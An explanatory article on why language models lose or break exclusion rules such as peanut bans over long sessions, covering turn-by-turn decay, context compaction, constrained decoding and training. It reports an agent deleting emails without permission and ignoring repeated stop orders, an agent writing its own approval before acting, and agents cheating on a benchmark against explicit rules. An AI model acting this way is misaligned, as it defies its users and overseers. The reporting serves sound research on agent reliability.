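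Starting each request with a fresh context also removes earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that deleting the history reduced self-conditioning in models that don't reason before answering. Asking those models to check their own answers did not fully eliminate it.

The main drawback is that the meals are harder to coordinate. A model that isn't shown Monday's dinner may suggest the same chicken and rice on Tuesday. It also can't keep the week within a budget, balance a heavy lunch with a light dinner or use up half a cabbage. Showing it all the earlier dishes would solve this, but would also bring back the long context and any mistakes in it. A short record of the dishes so far, the money left and the ingredients to use up would be a reasonable compromise.

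Another option is to have the model outline the whole week first and then write out each dish separately. Li and colleagues tested two systems that write stories in several stages. SuperWriter had 0.67 contradictions per 10,000 words and DOME had 1.03, both more than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing in the ordinary way. Working in stages didn't prevent contradictions, but the systems may have used weaker models, so these results don't show that it caused them.

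An outline can also introduce a violation. If it lists chicken satay for Thursday, the model later has to write a satay recipe and leave out peanut. It might substitute sunflower seed butter, or it might write the usual recipe, much as the models in Vasileva's test included a required word even when it contained a banned letter. The request for the outline also has to include the exclusion, and the model needs permission to replace a dish when it writes the recipe. Any replacement has to go into the record, or the shopping list will still include peanut butter.

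## Rules given once at the start of a long session

People talking to a chatbot usually mention an allergy once and expect every later menu to respect it, whereas a program that requests dishes one at a time can repeat the exclusion in every request. A rule given only once can fail in two ways. The model may follow it less and less while it is still in the context, or the software may delete it to make room. A user who is offered satay despite the allergy can't tell which of these happened, but the two need partly different fixes.

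### Fifty turns under the same rule

*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves et al., 2026) tested how well models follow a rule over 50 turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The rules came from a large archive of real chats and included "Don't use any pronouns" and "All responses must be snarky". A rule was kept only if it made sense for most tasks, three judging models usually agreed on whether an answer followed it, and models usually broke it when not asked to follow it. The last condition excluded rules that models would mostly follow without being told. The final pool had 1,446 rules.

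The researchers then generated 50 questions for each of 200 invented users and ran each user through seven schedules of rules, for a total of 1,400 conversations. In the simplest schedule, the user gives one rule in the first message and never mentions it again. In others, the user gives three rules at once, adds them one at a time, or replaces the current rule every five or ten turns. A reply counted as correct only if it followed every rule in force at that point.

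Across eleven models, accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by an average of 26% with a single rule, 38% with three rules given at the start, and 63% with rules added one at a time. The best model, Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12% with one rule, but 25% with three from the start and 40% with rules added one at a time.

The 63% reflects a harder task as well as a longer conversation, because those conversations begin with one rule and end with three. A fairer comparison is late in the conversation, when both schedules have three rules in force. Models still did worse there if the rules had arrived one at a time, even though two of those rules were more recent, so the age of a rule can't be the whole explanation. Canaverde and colleagues suggest that models have trouble retaining the earlier rules or combining them with the new ones.

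When the user replaced a rule, accuracy went back to about its first-turn level, even at turn 41, but it then fell faster than it had after the first turn. A long conversation evidently doesn't stop a model from following a rule it has just read. Restating an old rule might therefore also help, though perhaps less than giving a new one, because the model may have already broken the old rule in several replies.

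Some of the decline may have occurred because the rule was deleted, since the software dropped the earliest messages when a conversation outgrew the model's context window. One schedule avoids this problem by adding and replacing rules at random, so that every rule in force is at most 15 turns old. Accuracy under that schedule still fell by 27% on average and by 9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, though later turns may also have had more rules in force than the first.

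In a separate test, the model that judged the replies wrongly failed 11.5% of answers that followed their rule. These errors lower every score, but they shouldn't produce a decline over time unless later replies are harder to judge. More important for allergies, the study tested only rules about language, style, format and length. It excluded rules about content, such as "no peanut".

### Required phrases and forbidden bullet points

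SEQUOR's averages mix requirements with exclusions. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compares the two directly. In each trial, a model helps investigate a simulated fault in a web application, and on the second turn it reads a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three rules require it to begin every reply with "STATUS:", include the incident number, and end with an audit tag. The other five forbid bullet points, headings, code blocks, the first person and the word "however".

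The user keeps asking the model to continue the investigation. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks that report against all eight rules. Gamage ran 4,416 trials on twelve models but recorded the results rule by rule for only four of them. The table shows the share of reports that followed a given rule in the plain version of the test:

| Model and rule | 5 turns | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
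|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3: never write "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
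| Qwen 3.5: end with the audit tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 30 trials, so small differences mean little, but Mistral's fall from 22 reports in 30 to 6 in 30 is far too large to be due to chance. Its reports contained the incident number at every length, so someone who monitored the agent by looking for that number would have seen nothing wrong.

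The results support a narrower claim than the title's general difference between exclusions and requirements. The models followed most of the bans. Mistral avoided the first person in at least 97% of reports and "however" in at least 90%, which is consistent with how reliably models avoid forbidden words in short answers. Compliance clearly declined only for the bans on bullet points and code blocks. Qwen also often broke one of the requirements, leaving out the audit tag more often than not. Gemma, a much smaller model than Mistral's, broke the ban on bullet points twice in 363 trials and otherwise followed every rule.

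A ban is also easier to break than a requirement, because a single bullet anywhere in the report breaks the ban, while the incident number only has to appear once. A model that has investigated for 25 turns has more to report, and Gamage did not adjust for report length. If the chance of a bullet on each line stayed the same, longer reports would comply less often, as longer menus do. But length probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since reports would have to become about five times as long to take Mistral from 73% to 20%.

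### Why a ban might fade

Gamage's preferred explanation is that the policy file competes with a growing amount of other text for the model's attention. In a second version of the test, the software added about 10,000 tokens describing 20 tools the model didn't need. After five turns, this lowered compliance with the bullet-point ban from 73% to 50% for Mistral and from 60% to 10% for Qwen. The conversations never went much beyond 35,000 tokens, well within the models' context windows, so the software had not deleted the rules.

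The amount of text can't be the only factor. Gamage tested two other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, replacing the tool descriptions with neutral text at least as long. The neutral text produced 38% of the original effect in Gemini and none in Llama. Gamage also had no access to the models' attention weights, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

A simpler possibility is that the model copies required phrases from its own earlier replies. Each reply with the incident number puts another copy of it near the end of the context, so the model can repeat it without going back to the policy file. A reply without bullet points contains nothing to copy. If a reply does contain bullet points, the model may follow that example and break the rule again, an effect that Sinha and colleagues called self-conditioning. Qwen's trouble with the audit tag could have the same cause, because a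 model that omits the tag early on has few examples to follow.

Gamage accepts that repetition may explain part of the difference but doubts that it explains all of it, because the model didn't reliably include some required phrases even at the start. The experiment can't show whether repetition explains the whole difference. A better test would rewrite the model's earlier replies so that all of them obey every rule, then check whether compliance still falls by turn 25.

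If repetition does matter, peanut-free menus are a poor reminder because they don't show that anyone asked for peanut to be left out. A user could turn the exclusion partly into a requirement by asking the model to start each menu with "Excluded: peanut". This would keep the word close to the text the model is writing, but it wouldn't show that the menu is safe. Mistral kept printing the incident number above bullets it had been told not to use.

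Gamage argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as a real prohibition such as "never reveal internal server names", because both suppress something the model would otherwise write. An allergen ban might hold better than the formatting ban, because models probably have an unusually strong habit of using bullet points in reports and may give more weight to an allergy than to a house style. But it could also be broken more often, because the peanut in a satay sauce is much harder to recognize than a bullet point. The formatting results show that a ban can lose its effect while it is still in the context, but they don't measure how often this happens with allergens. Gamage names a direct test of real prohibitions as the next step.

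Gamage proposes restating the rules before compliance drops below half, which means at least every seven turns for Qwen and every ten for Mistral. Gamage writes in the abstract that this restores compliance, but the paper reports no test of it. Half is also far too low a threshold for an allergy, because by then every second report already breaks the rule.

### An inbox and a lost instruction

Restating a rule is harder if the software has deleted it. When a session nears the limit of the context window, many agents use compaction, which replaces the text so far with a summary. The summary is meant to let the agent continue its task, and it can do that well while omitting a rule about how to do it.

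In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, described an apparent example. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same process had worked on a small test inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which Yue said "lost my original instruction", and the agent began deleting emails. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's account and describes screenshots in which Yue tells the agent to stop three times in two minutes while it continues. Yue had to run to the computer to shut it down.

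The explanation is Yue's own, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records. Yue had some doubts about it, because the agent's settings had contained instructions to be proactive, and Yue had deleted the ones that were easy to find but might have missed some. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop, because those were new.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a simulated inbox of 460 emails and an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b. The user asked for suggestions, told the agent not to act without permission, and never gave it. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the user wrote something like "Keep going." No agent had deleted anything up to that point, but afterwards the agent deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions.

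Those 100 sessions came from 20 summaries, each continued five times with different wording. The clean record before compaction therefore covers only 20 separate runs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Comparing the summaries with one another gives stronger evidence. The agent deleted emails in two of the 25 sessions whose summary still contained the rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 whose summary no longer did (37%).

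The researchers also reran the sessions from the same summaries, with the rule restated in the user's first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete command in the same step. A restated rule may conflict with a misleading summary. In one published example, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam.

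### How many rules survive a summary

To measure the loss more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 "side constraints", rules that a user expects to last for a whole session. Some are exclusions, such as "Don't open or read any file in the confidential folder", and others are preferences, such as using metric units. They placed each rule in the first user message of 50 long chats, 50 tool-use sessions and 50 research sessions, which gave 750 cases for each type of session. One model then compacted each session, and another judged whether the summary still contained the rule.

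On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the range was very wide. These are the results for two models, each using two prompts for writing the summary. One is Anthropic's standard prompt. The other is Pi, which OpenClaw uses and which reserves a section of the summary for constraints and preferences.

| Summary written by | Work with tools | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
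| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

(The sessions for GPT-5.4-mini were longer, at about 220,000 tokens, and there were only 300 of each kind.)

The 17% is a plain average over eight methods, two of which don't write summaries. One keeps only the latest messages and the other picks out individual words, and both preserved almost none of the rules. Without these two, the average is 23%. The chat sessions are also harder than most real ones, because the researchers built each by joining about 128 separate conversations. A model could easily assume that a rule from the first conversation had lapsed, even though the rule began with "For the rest of this session". The 100,000-token research sessions weren't joined this way, and gpt-oss-120b still lost at least four fifths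 of the rules in them.

Results were little better for real rules. No method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 found in reports of software faults that coding agents had worked on.

Users can make a rule somewhat more likely to survive compaction by stating it later, calling it important or repeating it. In the sessions with tools, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of rules from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. The benefit of repetition levelled off after about 30 mentions. Rules also survived more often in short sessions, with up to about 90% kept in sessions of 10,000 tokens. The summaries were nearly as long for short sessions as for long ones, so in a long session much more material had to fit into the same few hundred tokens.

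One experiment by Wang and colleagues shows both problems. They gave gpt-oss-120b a request likely to make it break one of six rules, and let it either reply or use a tool. For example, the user had forbidden the model to send emails, then asked it to tell Sarah about a delay.

| What the model had in its context | Replies that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| The full session, without the rule | 28% |
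| The full session, with the rule in the first message | 73% |
| A summary of the session with the rule | 32% |
| A summary, with the rule added after it | 99.7% |

(The percentages leave out replies that the judge found unclear.)

After compaction, the model behaved almost as if the user had never stated the rule. It also broke the rule in about a quarter of cases when the rule was still in the context, 100,000 tokens back. When the rule was added at the end, just before the request, the model followed it 99.7% of the time in this test, so it was clearly able to interpret the rule. Some of the improvement over the full session may be due to the shorter context rather than the rule's position.

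### High scores with the rules missing

A developer may not notice the lost rules, because the agent's results don't necessarily get worse. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran coding and research agents on tasks lasting hours and varied how full the context could get before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The limit made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, did worse with frequent compaction on one of the three benchmarks, and possibly on a second.

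In one benchmark, the agent has to write its own version of an existing program. The first message sets three rules: don't copy the program, don't use the internet, and write something original. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth, and 2.65 from the thirtieth, even though the summary instructions included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Each summary after the first is based on the previous one, so a rule that is dropped stays missing unless someone restates it.

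Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary and never omitted all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73. The rise from 0.92 to 1.93 probably overstates how fast any one model loses the rules, because Claude's runs generally had fewer compactions. The later summaries therefore come mostly from the two GPT models, which omitted more than one rule on average from the start.

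Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to the agent's ability to reread its code and notes, which are still on disk after compaction. The rules were only in the conversation. Similarly, in 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build and 36.8% of their exclusions about what to leave alone. The exact rates are uncertain because the sessions contained only 269 constraints of all kinds, but the gap is large and resembles Gamage's result. A requested feature leaves a trace in the program, but a file that the agent was told not to touch looks like any other file.

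The summaries in these real sessions preserved 81% of constraints overall, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests. Over a third of the constraints in the real sessions described the product, and not all of them came from the first message of a very long session. The 81% is probably closer to what a user of a good coding agent would see at a single compaction.

An agent can lose a rule from its summary without going on to break it. In the program-writing benchmark, the agents that cheated started before the first compaction, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. An agent that was already cheating may also have had less reason to include the rule in its summary. The inbox experiment is better evidence that losing a rule changes what an agent does.

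### Storing the rule outside the summary

While a rule is still in the context, the software can easily restate it by copying it from the original message. Repeating the allergy list helped with the prescriptions in this way. Compaction replaces the original message with a summary, so a model that is then asked to remind itself of the user's restrictions can at best repeat what the summary kept.

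Suppose a parent writes, "My son has a peanut allergy. No peanut, and nothing labelled 'may contain'." The first summary of the session might read "family dinners, peanut-free, under £60 a week", which omits the rule about labels. The second might read "cheap family dinners, prefers no nuts". A reminder based on the second summary would present a hard constraint as a preference, and repeating it before every menu would not restore the original rule.

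The loss also compounds with each compaction. If every summary kept 81% of the rules in the previous one, 66% would remain after two compactions and 35% after five. Real losses may slow down, since a rule clear enough to survive once is more likely to survive again. A copy stored outside the summary avoids this repeated risk, because the software has to save it correctly only once and can then insert it after every compaction and before every menu.

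Wang and colleagues built a system of this kind. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting rule to a separate list. After compaction, the software puts the list at the end of the summary. The list contained 90% of the rules in the chats, 94% in the sessions with tools and 95% in the research sessions. With the list, the model chose the compliant answer in 93% to 96% of test questions, compared with about 54% without it. Telling the summarizer more firmly to preserve every rule worked much less well, keeping at most 38% of them in the chats.

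For each rule, the small model writes one sentence of its own and keeps a short quotation as evidence, so the list does not store the user's full wording. This is safer than summarizing the rule repeatedly, but the label warning in the parent's message could still be lost at this step. The small model's instructions also exclude background facts, requests that apply only to the current task, and uncertain cases. "I can't have peanuts, so never include them" would probably get onto the list, but "My son has a peanut allergy", mentioned in passing, might be left off as a background fact.

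Keeping every user message word for word avoids that judgement. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, describe an agent that does this. When it needs room, a program removes old search results, file contents and finished steps, but never anything the user wrote. Their evidence is a single session of 89 tasks, so the method's reliability is still unclear. User messages often take up little space, however. In Wang and colleagues' sessions with tools, users wrote only 9 of about 120 messages on average. In their chat sessions, users wrote about half the messages, so a separate list would save more space there.

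An application that asks about allergies on a form can store the answers and put them in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places at the top of the context, instead of searching the conversation for them. In Salle and colleagues' experiments, the system prompt was restored unchanged after every compaction, while rules in the first user message survived only if the summary included them. But models follow rules less reliably when they are at the top of a long context, so the application should also repeat the answers just before each new menu.

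Stored rules also need updating. If rules can only be added, the inbox agent's instruction to wait will remain after the user says "go ahead and delete them", and a parent's rule against eggs will remain after their child has outgrown the allergy. Letting the user edit the rules in a form works better than making the model guess which ones have lapsed.

Even a perfect copy of the rule does not guarantee that the agent will obey it. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even though the user had just restated the rule. The delete command worked whenever the agent called it. If the software had waited for the user to press a button before running the command, the agent could not have deleted any email without permission, whatever the summary had left out.

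## Forbidden words and banned ingredients

A model can also break a ban in a prompt of two or three sentences, so a long context is not the only cause. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana studied such failures with 2,500 prompts like "The capital of France is ___" and "Spill the ___". Each had one natural answer, and the model had to reply with exactly one English word other than that answer.

The prompts came in five groups of 500: idioms, facts, common sense, short scenes with an obvious completion, and surreal sentences. Rana accepted a prompt only if another language model gave the intended word without being shown it.

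### How strongly a prompt pulls towards a word

Rana measured this pull as *semantic pressure*, or P₀, the probability that the model answers with the word when nothing forbids it. P₀ adds up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "Paris" and "paris", but leaves out longer words like "Parisian". Rana then added a sentence forbidding the word and drew 16 answers to each prompt, for a total of 40,000.

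| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that used it despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, summarizes the relation:

violation rate = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

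The curve gives a failure rate of 5% for a word the model would never have used, 17% for one it would have used half the time, and 45% for one it was certain to use. It fits the averages in the table well, but single prompts vary widely around it. Semantic pressure therefore predicts the failure rate across a large set of prompts better than it predicts whether the model will break a particular ban.

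The ban cut use of the forbidden word by about half in the prompts that pulled most strongly toward it. In the 1,004 prompts with the weakest pull, the ban made no difference on average. It lowered the word's probability by about 2 percentage points in 942 of them. In the other 62, where the forbidden word became the model's most likely answer, it raised the probability by an average of 41 points, which cancelled out the small reductions.

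### Why the ban fails

Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban was the forbidden word. In 39.9% of the 624 failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 10 points, but not by enough. In 32.9%, it made little difference. In the remaining 27.2%, it made the word more likely, presumably because of *priming*, where mentioning a word makes the model more likely to produce it. The ban also raised the word's probability in 12.8% of the successes, so priming makes failure more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

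A popular explanation is that the model notices the forbidden word and overlooks the "do not". Rana tested a version of this by comparing how much attention the model gave to each. The forbidden word did receive more attention than "Do not" in 90% of failures, but it also did so in 93% of successes, so this can't be what separates them. (Rana's first version of the paper, from January 2026, didn't make this comparison and had several other errors. The figures here come from a corrected version with all experiments rerun.)

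The difference appears late in the network. The model has 28 layers, which process the text one after another, and Rana estimated the forbidden word's probability after each. It stayed close to zero until the last six layers. For prompts with a strong pull toward the word, the probability without the ban ended at 94% for failures and 93% for successes. With the ban, it ended at 86% for failures and 22% for successes.

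Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier in the text, and a feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately. In the last layer, attention lowered the forbidden word's score and the feed-forward network raised it. In failures, the feed-forward network raised the score more and attention lowered it less. Part of this difference follows from the definition, since a failure is a case where the forbidden word ends with the highest score.

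Rana's replacement experiment gives better evidence of cause. Rana ran each prompt with the ban but replaced one layer's internal state with that layer's state from a run without the ban. This changed nothing in the early layers, but in the last layer it raised the banned word's probability by 38 points in prompts where the ban had worked, so the ban had been suppressing the word at that layer.

These results all come from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, giving one-word answers. The format is also unusually harsh, because "the capital of France" has only one correct answer and the model must either break the ban or answer wrongly. The percentages probably don't carry over to larger models or longer answers. In Vasileva's tests, models avoided a forbidden word in about 90% of answers, though probably few of those words were as hard to avoid as "Paris".

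*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models for priming. After the instruction "do not mention X", the researchers inserted up to 1,024 tokens of other text and measured the probability of X. In most of the models, X was more likely soon after the ban than after the longest insertions, and text on a related topic strengthened the effect. GPT-OSS-20B, which was one of the two largest models in the set and the most recent kind, showed little or no effect. However, the main measure compares short insertions with long ones, so it may partly reflect models' tendency to repeat words they have just read. Several of the nine, such as GPT-2, also had no training in following instructions.

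### A recipe that calls for peanut

Suppose a user with a peanut allergy asks for chicken satay. The model writes a title, marinates the chicken, and gets to "For the sauce, whisk the coconut milk with 100 g of smooth". Without the allergy, the next word would almost certainly be "peanut". At a semantic pressure of 95%, Rana's curve would predict a violation in 42% of cases. A current model writing a recipe should do much better, partly because it has good alternatives such as sunflower seed butter. But if the general pattern holds, the model is most likely to include the allergen at this point in the recipe.

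The pull toward peanut was far weaker when the model still had to choose a dish. A request for "a chicken dinner" has hundreds of reasonable answers, so the model can easily choose something other than satay. Once it starts a satay recipe, each line makes peanut more likely. An exclusion should therefore be easiest to follow when the model is choosing the dish, but a user who asks for satay by name has already made that choice.

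Rana suggests not naming the forbidden word, for example by banning a whole category or stating what to use instead. This is untested, and it could only help with failures caused by priming, about a quarter of the total. It would not be worth the risk for an allergy, because a model told only to make its sauces with sunflower seed butter could still put chopped peanuts on the noodles. Naming both the allergen and the substitute keeps the exclusion clear and gives the model something else to write.

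### How to block a token

With *constrained decoding*, a program stops the model from writing the word at all. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the general procedure. Each time the model has computed its probabilities for the next token, a separate program takes two steps before the sampling:

1. It checks, for each token in the vocabulary, whether the text so far plus that token would still satisfy the constraint.
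2. It sets the probability of every token that fails to zero, so that the sampling procedure can pick only from the rest.

Suppose the satay recipe has reached "100 g of smooth", and the model gives "peanut" a probability of 90%, "almond" 4%, "sunflower" 3% and everything else 3%. Blocking "peanut" scales up the other probabilities to total 100%, so "almond" rises to 40% and "sunflower" to 30%. Their ratio stays the same because the block only removes a word, without giving the model any information about the allergy. The most likely replacement is therefore almond, which is unsafe for someone who also has to avoid tree nuts.

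Words that span several tokens are also hard to block. If the vocabulary splits "peanut" into "pe" and "anut", blocking "pe" also rules out any other word that starts with that token, perhaps "pepper" or "pesto". Blocking only "anut" lets the model write "pe" and then forces it to finish some other word. In *Decoding-Level Taboo* (2026), the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 12B fell to 1% when the program blocked tokens in the middle of words. Accuracy was 81% when it blocked only the first token of a word, even though the program intervened much more often. A model blocked at the start of a word can switch to a synonym or a description.

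### Three kinds of ban in a game of Taboo

*Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani et al., 2026) uses the party game Taboo to compare constrained decoding with two other methods. Each card in the game gives a player a word to describe so that others can guess it, and forbids the most obvious clues. The researchers took 194 cards from an Italian edition and asked two open models for descriptions of up to 30 words. A description passed if it avoided the answer, the forbidden words, and any word with the same root as a forbidden word.

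The simplest method was *prompting*, in which the researchers listed the forbidden words in the request. They also tried two forms of constrained decoding. One listed the forbidden tokens for each card in advance and blocked them throughout. The other let the model write freely and checked each word as soon as it was complete. If the word was forbidden, the program went back to the word's first token, blocked that token at that position only, and let the model continue.

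| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | gpt-oss-20b without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 34.0% | 24.7% |
| Prompting | 91.2% | 97.4% | 72.2% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 92.3% | 82.5% |
| Words checked as they appear | 96.4% | 87.1% | 82.0% |
| Internal features edited | 55.7% | not tested | not tested |

Constrained decoding blocked tokens in advance, and none of the three setups used a forbidden word. The only failures were descriptions that gave away the answer, which the prompt had not told the models to avoid and the program didn't block. These failures make constrained decoding look worse than prompting for gpt-oss-20b with reasoning. Without reasoning, gpt-oss-20b gave away the answer on 17.5% of cards under constrained decoding and on 12.9% with no ban.

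Blocking tokens in advance also removed many harmless ones. One card forbade the phrase "per la miseria", an Italian exclamation that contains the words for "for" and "the". The program blocked all 2,171 tokens that shared a beginning with any of those words, including the word for "width". It blocked an average of 469 tokens per card. Checking complete words avoids this, but the program sometimes has to discard text and rewrite it.

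With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b followed the listed rules on 97.4% of cards, compared with 72.2% without it. A model that reasons can draft a description, notice a forbidden word and replace it before answering. But some of the gain may come from a repetition penalty, which Candussio and colleagues applied only in the reasoning condition. This penalty makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. In common software it also covers the prompt, which contained the forbidden words.

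The last method was meant to suppress the concept behind each forbidden word. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal state down into thousands of features, each ideally standing for one concept. They found the feature that responded most strongly to each forbidden word, then pushed the model's state away from those features while it wrote. The model was not given the list of forbidden words, so the fair comparison is with no ban. The pass rate rose from 34.0% with no ban to 55.7% with this method, still far below the rate with a plain instruction. Changing the model's state also disrupted the writing. In a sample that people read, 45% of these descriptions switched out of Italian, and one described semolina as a small hard bump on the skin.

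People guessed the answer from 38% of the descriptions written under constrained decoding and 23% of those written under prompting. The sample was small, but it suggests that a model blocked from using a word can find other words for the same thing. That helps in a game of Taboo, but in a recipe it lets peanut get past a ban on the word "peanut". About 6% of the descriptions written under constrained decoding also switched languages, and a program that blocks only the Italian word for peanut would let the English one through.

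### Training a model to leave out five ingredients

A developer can also train a model to follow a ban. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to avoid garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar, then tested it on 100 dishes that were not in the training data.

Agarwal tried two kinds of training, neither of which stated the rule. For supervised fine-tuning, the model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, a program replaced each banned ingredient with a fixed substitute, such as olive oil for butter, and the model learned to imitate the cleaned recipes. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight recipes for each of 300 dishes. Each recipe's reward was the share of the five banned ingredients it left out, and training made the higher-scoring recipes more likely.

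| Test on 100 new dishes | Before training | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists none of the five when asked what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Lists at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Ingredients it names as ones it avoids, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Both methods worked on the first test, but they damaged the model's knowledge of ordinary cooking. The model trained by reinforcement learning named any of the five ingredients only 14% of the time when asked what a professional chef would put in a traditional dish.

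The reward explains much of this. Suppose the model writes eight recipes for garlic bread, and two leave out garlic. Those two score higher, so training adjusts the parameters to make "garlic" less likely. The reward depends only on whether the word is present, and it is never computed on sentences where "garlic" is the right word, such as "a chef would use garlic" or "I avoid garlic". Training therefore doesn't prevent the word from becoming less likely there too. Making it unlikely everywhere is a simpler change than making it unlikely only in the model's own recipes, and it earns the same reward. Fine-tuning probably did less damage because the model was imitating whole recipes, which preserved some of the surrounding knowledge.

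Agarwal tried to fix this by rewarding the model for leaving the ingredients out when asked what it would use, and for including them when asked what a chef would use. Throughout training, whenever one reward rose, the other fell. The model ended up using the banned ingredients almost everywhere, and only 3% of its own lists were free of them. The experiment shows only that this fix failed at a small scale, and a larger model or a better-designed reward might learn the distinction.

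The scores for naming avoided ingredients are harder to interpret. Few dishes traditionally contain all five, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge would score well below five. The untrained model had no ban to report, so its score of 0.48 doesn't measure self-knowledge. The trained models still scored lower than that, and adding 20 training examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not help. Although a trained model couldn't list its banned ingredients, it predicted its own recipes with 88% accuracy when asked which ingredients it would use in a particular dish.

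For allergies, 90% is much too low, since nearly every weekly menu would contain a violation. Training is also a poor fit for exclusions that differ from user to user. A model that has lost information about the ingredients chefs normally use can't warn someone about what a restaurant's satay is likely to contain.

A recipe could also pass the test without helping anyone who has to limit sugar, because the cleaned recipes used maple syrup instead, which is mostly sugar. Peanut butter, however, would count as a violation of the ban on butter.

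### Blocking "peanut" and excluding peanut

These problems come from banning a word to exclude a substance. The table shows what happens to six lines of a recipe when a program blocks every form of the word "peanut".

| Line the model would write | With "peanut" blocked | For someone with a peanut allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Stir in 100 g of peanut butter | Blocked | Dangerous |
| Stir in 100 g of groundnut paste | Allowed | Dangerous |
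| Serve with satay sauce | Allowed | Dangerous |
| Stir in 100 g of sunflower seed butter | Allowed | Safe, if the label agrees |
| Shop-bought satay sauce contains peanut | Blocked | A useful warning |
| Use sunflower seed butter, not peanut butter | Blocked | A useful instruction |

The block handles two of the six lines correctly. It misses groundnut, another name for peanut, and satay, a composite food of the kind that caused trouble in the elimination diets. It also removes both sentences that would help the reader.

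A longer list of forbidden words catches more dangerous lines but also blocks more safe text. A developer could add "groundnut", "arachis" and "satay", then dishes that usually contain peanut, such as gado-gado (an Indonesian salad) and mafé (a West African stew). But with "satay" on the list, the model can't write a satay recipe based on sunflower seeds or tell the user to avoid satay in restaurants. No list of words can avoid this tradeoff, because the same word appears in both dangerous and helpful sentences.

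*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes two GPT-5-mini answers to a user with a tree-nut allergy who asked for help making macarons, small cakes that usually contain ground almonds. When the allergy was in its context, the model warned that classic macarons contain almond flour and offered a nut-free meringue instead. When it relied on a memory system that had stored the allergy but didn't retrieve it, the model gave a recipe with 110 g of almond flour. Both answers contain the words "almond flour", so a block on "almond" would have removed the warning from the safe one.

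The memory system failed because it searched for similar wording or topics, and "tree-nut allergy" and "macarons" have little of either in common. Across 125 tasks of this kind, GPT-5-mini took the stored fact into account 84% of the time when the fact was in its context. When a memory system had to find the fact first, the best of the six tested reached 14.4%, although some could recall almost every fact when asked directly. Software that looks for related words to decide when to remind a model of an allergy will therefore often miss dishes that contain the allergen.

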